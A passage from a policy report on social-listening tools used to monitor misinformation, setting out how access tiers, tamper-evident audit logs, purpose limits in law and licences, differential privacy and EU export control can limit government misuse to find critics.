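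This protects them only partly, since the official may not believe them or may punish them anyway. It also takes decisions away from the people who know most about the country. The local director would probably recognise the new commissioners as party loyalists long before anyone abroad did. The group needs a safe way for the director to warn it, and it should be able to suspend an account without revealing who gave the warning.

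### Who pays for the reviewer

Abu-Fadel reports that Arbiter is free during testing and that SimPPL has not yet worked out how to fund it for newsrooms with little money. Mehta lists the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Wikimedia, Google and the Goethe-Institut among SimPPL's supporters, and says SimPPL and its collaborators have raised $2.5 million. DW Akademie also lists UNDP as a supporter. There is no public evidence that any of these supporters has influenced who may use Arbiter.

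Having many funders makes SimPPL less dependent on any one, but some have other interests in the outcome. Google owns YouTube, whose research team also gives SimPPL access to data, so the group could lose both funding and data in a dispute with one company. UNDP has to work with governments. In the hypothetical case, if a UN agency had paid for the commission's access as part of a larger election programme, suspending that access could embarrass the agency and strain its relations with the government. SimPPL might then wait for more evidence while the searches continued.

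Public bodies could also become paying customers. A regulator or a commission may have a budget for monitoring when a local newsroom does not. Logically turned to governments after its app for the public lost its audience. If a commission paid a third of the group's salaries, suspending that customer could force the group to dismiss the person who reviews the logs.

Suppose that 100 organisations each run 50 searches a month and a reviewer needs three minutes for each search. Reviewing all 5,000 searches would take 250 hours a month, more than one full-time employee could do. If the tool returns accounts in only a tenth of the searches, and the reviewer reads only those, the work falls to 25 hours. Restricting account lists to users who need them would therefore make auditing feasible for a small nonprofit, as well as protecting the people on the lists.

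A hosted tool can also close because money runs out or its owner loses interest. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Open Letter To Meta*, Meta gave CrowdTangle to election officials in all 50 US states in 2020. Meta closed it for everyone four years later. If a group like SimPPL had to shut down its servers, all users of its hosted tool would lose access, including honest newsrooms. A copy on the commission's own servers could keep running, with nobody outside the commission to review its use.

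## What each safeguard can do, and who is able to enforce it

Written rules did little to determine what happened in these cases. Facebook had no public rule against surveillance by developers, but it still cut off Geofeedia. Logically had a binding ethics charter, but there is no record of it refusing a client. Officials in Bac Kan broke no rule when they used SocialBeat to find hostile users. Access control, auditing and purpose limitation all need someone outside the monitoring office who can notice a breach and act on it.

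### Access control

Vetting can stop a bad customer before it receives anything. A small group can take its questions from the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which contain a checklist for companies that sell surveillance technology abroad. It advises them to ask how the buyer will use the product, study the human rights situation in the country and consider whether the product could pass to someone else. One red flag is a buyer with an "obvious relationship" with a foreign government that has a record of repression.

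In a country with weak rule of law, that red flag would apply to nearly every public body, including a health ministry that wants to answer rumours about a vaccine. Refusing them all would do some harm and protect few critics. It makes more sense to approve such a ministry for fewer functions:

| Tier | What the user sees | Who might need it | What it can still expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Summaries of claims, with rounded totals | Health ministry, electoral commission | Little, unless a claim names someone |
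| Posts | The text of posts, without account names | Fact-checkers | The author, if the user pastes the text into a platform's search box |
| Accounts | Names, links between accounts, who posted first | Researchers investigating fake accounts | Anyone who started or spread a claim |

The group could open the third tier for one investigation at a time, with an end date and the approval of two people, at least one of them outside the country.

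Vetting also goes out of date, as with the hypothetical electoral commission that was taken over after eight months. If approvals expire every 90 days, a captured commission loses its access even when nobody abroad has noticed the takeover. But an honest newsroom could also lose its tool during election week because a reviewer was ill. Letting only the account functions expire would reduce that risk.

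Revocation usually comes after some damage. Geofeedia, for example, kept the posts it had already collected.

### What an audit log must hold

A log that records only logins is nearly useless, because the same analyst can search for a rumour at ten o'clock and an organiser at eleven. A reviewer needs at least the following:

| Entry | What the reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A named user, not a shared login | Who ran the search |
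| Date and time | Whether the search followed a political event |
| Exact search terms and filters | Whether the user was looking for a claim or a person |
| Stated purpose | Whether the search fits it |
| Number and type of results | Whether the tool returned accounts |
| Exports | What may have left the system |
| Changes to permissions | Who switched on a restricted function |

Such a log could settle some of the disputes in earlier cases. For example, the search terms would show whether ICE's contractors look only for threats or also for criticism.

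The log should not store the names that a search returned, because a thief could then steal a list of protesters. It can instead store a keyed fingerprint of each account name, a code that only someone with a secret key can reproduce. If police later arrest an organiser, the organiser's lawyer could ask the reviewer to compute the code for that account and look for it in the log. A match would prove that the tool had returned the account, which nobody has been able to establish in Thailand or Vietnam, but not that the search caused the arrest.

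For automatic flags, the log should also record the reason for the flag. Revilla and colleagues link the people and things mentioned in a message into a network, then remove those that don't affect the classifier's label. On average, they could remove 75.2% of the network without changing the label. With this method, a reviewer would have a short list of what led to the label, but would still have to judge whether it was fair.

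### Who reads the log

Whoever reads the log has to be independent of the people whose activity it records and able to suspend them. In Karnataka, that could be a retired judge from outside the Home Department. A nonprofit could appoint a small panel based abroad.

Reading a random sample catches habits better than single acts. If a reviewer reads a share *q* of all searches and an analyst runs *n* improper ones, the chance of catching at least one is:

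1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A reviewer who checks a 5% sample of searches has a 64% chance of catching an analyst who runs 20 improper searches, but only a 5% chance of catching one who runs a single improper search. One search can export thousands of names, so the reviewer should read every search that returns accounts and sample the rest.

### How to detect tampering

Software can make a log difficult to alter unnoticed by chaining its entries together. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a different fingerprint. Each entry *r* gets a fingerprint *h* that also covers the one before it:

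*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Suppose a log has 400 entries and an official deletes number 173. The fingerprints from that point on no longer match. But if the official controls the computer, they can recalculate the fingerprints in a moment, and the log will look intact again.

Someone outside the agency therefore needs to keep a record of the chain's fingerprints. If the software sends the latest fingerprint to the research group every midnight, the group can later ask for the log, recalculate the chain and compare the result with the fingerprints it received. With SHA-256, a common method, each fingerprint takes up only 32 bytes, and it reveals nothing about the searches. An official could still delete a new entry undetected before the midnight message, unless the software sends a fingerprint after every search.

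A chained log can't reveal a search that the software never recorded, but an outside count can help detect the omission. If a data supplier has answered 9,000 requests and the log accounts for only 6,000, somebody has to explain the other 3,000.

A log of searches doesn't protect anyone if the abuser controls it. The abuser can switch off recording, run a second copy of the software, enter "election misinformation" as the purpose of every search and choose who reviews the log. The log could also help the abuser, because it would show which analyst had been looking into the ruling party's fake accounts. Officials can also show it to donors and journalists who ask about oversight.

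### Purpose limitation in law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known version of the rule. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Public posts count as personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. A health agency that collected posts to answer vaccine rumours would struggle to justify later searching those posts for the organisers of a protest against the health minister.

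The article treats further processing for scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards. This helps a university reuse an old collection of posts to study how rumours spread, but it would be a weak justification for sending the police a list of names.

Independent authorities can investigate and fine organisations that break the regulation. It covers organisations established in the EU even when they process data about people elsewhere. If a European group hosted a tool for a Thai ministry, a protester in Bangkok could therefore complain to a regulator that the ministry does not control. The group's duties would be narrower if it only processed data on the ministry's instructions. If the ministry ran a downloaded copy on its own computers, the protester would have to rely on Thai law.

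The state security exemption in Thailand's data protection act also covers financial security, forensic science and cybersecurity, according to the English text from PDPA Thailand. The Anti-Fake News Center puts government policy and national security in the same category of news, so the ministry could argue that much of its monitoring falls under the exemption. India's act has similar exemptions. The GDPR does not cover national security either, and a separate directive governs police work on crime. The main difference is that European courts can examine whether an exemption applies.

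### Purpose limitation in contract

A model's maker can forbid certain uses in its licence. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) do this while letting people download, change and share the model. BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM language model under such a licence in 2022. One clause bars law enforcement uses such as predicting from a person's writing that they will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too.

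A RAIL licence is not open source under the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, rejects licences that exclude a group of people or a field of activity. The Free Software Foundation also requires that users be free to run a program for any purpose. Both have practical reasons as well as principled ones. A programmer who combines 50 components can't check 50 lists of forbidden uses, and a ban on "surveillance" could cover a newspaper's investigation of a minister's troll farm. A group that adopts a RAIL licence may lose contributors and users who accept only standard terms.

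In return it gets a promise that is hard to enforce against a government. To sue a foreign state for breaking the licence, the group would need to:

1. prove that the state ran the software and used it for something forbidden
2. find a court with jurisdiction
3. overcome the state's immunity
4. show that it has suffered a loss or is entitled to another remedy
5. collect the money, or get an order that officials will obey.

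American law makes foreign states immune from most lawsuits, with exceptions that include commercial activity. A ministry that signed a software contract might fall under that exception, and the contract could also waive immunity and require arbitration abroad. A security service that anonymously downloaded free code has signed no contract that could contain these terms.

The people under surveillance are in an even weaker position because they are not parties to the licence. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier finding that Ethiopia had used FinFisher spyware against opposition members and journalists abroad. An Ethiopian-born American sued Ethiopia, alleging that it had infected his computer in Maryland with software from the FinFisher family. In 2017 a US appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the alleged wrong had taken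 place outside the United States.

A licence is more useful against a company with assets in a country whose courts work. Meta got Voyager Labs to pay and to delete data, although this took 23 months and required Meta's lawyers. A licence can also give a careful public agency's legal department a reason to say no.

### Purpose limitation in design

The third approach is to build a tool that is hard to use for other purposes. Its maker can leave out account names, delete posts after a short time or withhold results for groups below a minimum size. An analyst then has less data to misuse, whatever the law or contract allows.

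Each measure has a drawback. Leaving out account names hinders research into fake accounts, as in the fuel-price example. If the tool deletes posts after 30 days, officials can't search its archive for a politician's old posts, as somebody may have done with Pannika Wanich's. But fact-checkers also can't use it to see that a rumour has returned from last year's election, and officials can collect old posts again if the posts are still online.

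Minimum group sizes have a less obvious weakness. Suppose that a tool never shows names and answers only questions about groups of at least 50 accounts. An analyst wants to know what one nurse in a small town thinks about the rise in fuel prices. The analyst knows that only one account in the town's discussion mentions nursing in its profile, and asks two questions:

| Question | Accounts | Against the rise |
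|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the town that discussed fuel prices | 51 | 34 |
| The same, without profiles that mention nursing | 50 | 33 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Both questions meet the minimum, so the analyst can subtract one answer from the other and learn that the nurse opposes the rise. The analyst can do the same with any other opinion the tool records. Raising the minimum to 500 wouldn't help, because 501 and 500 also differ by one.

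Rounding to the nearest ten would hide the difference here, since 34 and 33 both become 30. But if the real totals were 35 and 34, the tool would show 40 and 30, and the analyst would know that removing the nurse had changed the total. The tool could instead block questions that overlap too much with earlier ones. It would then have to store every question, and two analysts with separate logins could each ask one and compare the answers.

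A stronger method, differential privacy, adds a random error to every answer. For any two sets of data that differ by one person, it requires that:

Pr[answer from the first] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[same answer from the second]

The smaller *ε* is, the less an answer can reveal about whether one person is in the data. A standard way to meet the condition for a simple count is to draw the error from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, the difference between two answers has a typical error (standard deviation) of 4, which is enough to hide a real difference of 1. If the analyst could ask both questions 400 times with fresh errors and average the results, the typical error would fall to 0.2 and the nurse's opinion would be visible again. The tool therefore also has to limit the total number of questions.

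An error of this size can hide a rumour shared by only three accounts, though it hardly matters when 5,000 share it. Arbiter was useful to Duuya Baatar in Mongolia because of small early signals, so a tool built this way would be more useful to a ministry than to an investigative reporter.

These measures also can't hide what is public, so the analyst could still open the platform and read the nurse's posts. The design does prevent the analyst from easily searching thousands of people at once by opinions the software has inferred. That protection lasts only while someone other than the analyst controls the software. A programmer with a copy of the code and the original posts could remove the minimum group size in an afternoon.

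### Whether export control covers listening software

Export control would let a government decide whether a maker can sell to a foreign buyer. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) requires exporters to get a licence before sending listed items out of the EU. These are mostly goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The list includes several kinds of surveillance technology, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls.

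One entry on the list covers systems that search the traffic on a national internet backbone by "hard selectors" and map the relationships between people. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which updated the list, defines hard selectors as data related to an individual, such as a name, an email address or group affiliations. A listening tool can make similar searches and maps, but it uses posts on platforms. According to the Council's guidelines, the entry does not apply to social networks or commercial search engines. Ordinary listening software is therefore probably not on the list.

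Article 5 of the regulation can also cover products that are not on the list. National authorities can require a licence if they tell the exporter that a cyber-surveillance product may be intended for repression. An exporter that learns of such a plan must notify them. The guidelines do not mention social listening, but their explanations show where it might qualify:

| Condition | Explanation in the guidelines | A listening tool |
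|---|---|---|
| Specially designed for surveillance of people | Surveillance was the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses | A brand-monitoring tool fails; a product built to find protesters could pass |
| Covert | People cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance | Disputed, because the posts are public |
| Intended for repression or serious rights violations | The exporter has positive knowledge; a mere possibility is not enough | Depends on what the buyer has revealed |

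On the second condition, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, doubts that facial recognition software could count as covert if its pictures come from cameras that everyone can see. Social listening tools that read public posts raise the same problem. But the guidelines also accept that surveillance in a public space can be covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose that the people affected do not know about. A vaccine-rumour database that police search for protesters fits that description fairly well.

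The first condition will exclude more products. The regulation's preamble lists marketing among the uses that generally carry no such risk, and most listening software began as a marketing tool. Talkwalker would probably fall outside the rule, while Qianyue, had a European company made it, would probably fall inside because it was advertised as able to find calls for human rights protests. Yet both could run the same search for a protest organiser. The guidelines also treat marketing that mentions covert surveillance as a red flag, but a seller can avoid that by leaving it out of its brochure.

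Many of the makers in these cases are outside the EU. Zignal and SimPPL are American, Logically is British and GoLaxy is Chinese. The closest European example is Insikt AI, the Barcelona company that Logically bought. If it exported its relationship-mapping software from Spain, it would have to consider whether the software was designed mainly for surveillance.

### How the EU uses these powers

EU authorities approve most applications to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024, they received 320 applications covering 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Interception systems accounted for 233 of them. The authorities issued 293 licences and 13 denials, refusing about 4% of the cases they decided. Companies may avoid applying when they expect a refusal, so the low refusal rate doesn't by itself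 prove that officials are lax.

Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 EU member states and found that they routinely license exports of surveillance technology to countries with well-documented records of abuse, including from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The EU regulation requires governments only to "consider" a destination's human rights record, and the Commission's annual figures are too general to show which company sold what to whom.

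SIPRI found in 2024 that authorities had made little use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters did not understand it. Companies had asked for practical examples, but the final guidelines included no case studies. A listening tool sold to an electoral commission would make a good case study. The European Commission (2026) has since begun evaluating the whole regulation, and the evaluation could settle whether software that analyses public posts can count as covert.

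### Whether published code needs a licence

The EU's export list exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. According to Commission guidance for researchers on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this covers only code that is already public, so the first release of listed software may need a licence. Aalto University's *Exemptions from export license requirements (De-controls)* gives staff the same warning about uploading newly written code.

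This should not matter for most listening tools, because the software isn't on the list. Article 5 is also unlikely to stop a general release, since someone who publishes code for anyone to use rarely has positive knowledge of what a particular ministry intends to do with it. The result is similar in the United States, where, according to the Linux Foundation, published open-source software is "not subject to" the main export regulations.

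The exemption for public software gives makers of listed software a reason not to vet users. Software can still qualify if it requires a fee or registration, as long as anyone can pay or register. But under the guidance, it no longer counts as public if the maker decides individually who gets access. A group that vetted every applicant to keep out security services could therefore need export licences. It could have avoided this by first lawfully publishing the same code for everyone, including those services.

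### The case for releasing tools anyway

The best argument for releasing a research tool is that governments can already buy this kind of software, as Telangana set out to do, or build it around a free model, as Qianyue's operators tried to. Withholding the tool would hardly limit them, but small newsrooms and civic groups have fewer alternatives. Published code also lets activists learn how a monitoring team might find them.

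The argument that governments already have the means to find their critics is largely right about national security services, but "governments" also include district police offices and electoral commissions with no programmers. Suppose 100 public offices want to find their critics and 80 already can. The argument applies to those 80. Whether release does harm depends on the other 20, and on how much easier a free, well-documented tool would make it for them to find critics.

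Ministries often need other help more than they need code. Somebody has to pay for social media posts, keep the data connections working, adapt the software to local languages and train staff. A research group that does all this for a ministry helps it much more than one that only releases code to download. The group's good name may also make a list of protesters look like the output of a respected misinformation project.

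General methods, such as grouping posts by claim, are the easiest to defend releasing, because newsrooms need them and security services can get them elsewhere. It is much harder to defend installing a complete system, with live data and account rankings, in an office that no court can restrain. A group can publish the methods and host the complete system itself.

### Four questions about each case

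A safeguard that depends on the tool's maker works only if the maker can see misuse, stop it, prove it and penalise it enough to make the next customer hesitate. The table also includes platforms and parent organisations where they had more control than the maker. A platform that wanted to act against a police supplier in Vietnam could not rely on public records like those that exposed Geofeedia.

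| Case, and who could act | See misuse? | Stop it? | Prove it? | Impose a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Fake News Center, Thailand: no software maker publicly named | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reputa, Vietnam: Viettel | Unknown | Only if its owner, the defence ministry, allows it | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Karnataka's planned system: no supplier known | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Only with an outside reviewer | Depends on the contract |
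| GoLaxy: its parent institute | At first, through its own servers | At first; later only as a part-owner | Unlikely once agencies ran the software | Could have refused sales, but sought these customers |
| Qianyue: OpenAI | The sales pitch and code, not the finished tool | The accounts, not the tool | That users worked on it, not that they ran it | Lost accounts and publicity |
| Qianyue: Meta, through Llama | No | No | No | Only on paper, through its licence |
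| ICE: Zignal | Perhaps, if it hosts the tool | Perhaps, by suspending access | Unknown | Could end the contract; no sign that it has |
| British government: Logically | Searches, but not what officials did next | Could end the contract | Only what happened on its platform | Loss of service; no public example |
| Geofeedia: Facebook, Instagram and Twitter | Not until the ACLU showed them | Yes, by cutting off their data | Yes, with the emails | Yes, the loss of three feeds |
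| Dataminr: Twitter | In part | Yes, but it let most police alerts continue | Reporters did, with police records | Some lost contracts |
| Voyager Labs: Meta | Yes, according to its complaint | Yes, through a settlement | No court ruled on it | Yes, a payment and deleted data |
| Arbiter: SimPPL | Yes, if it logs searches | Yes, by closing access | The search, but not what followed | Loss of access |
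| Any tool released as code: its authors | No | No | Only if someone else finds evidence | Public criticism, or a lawsuit where courts work |
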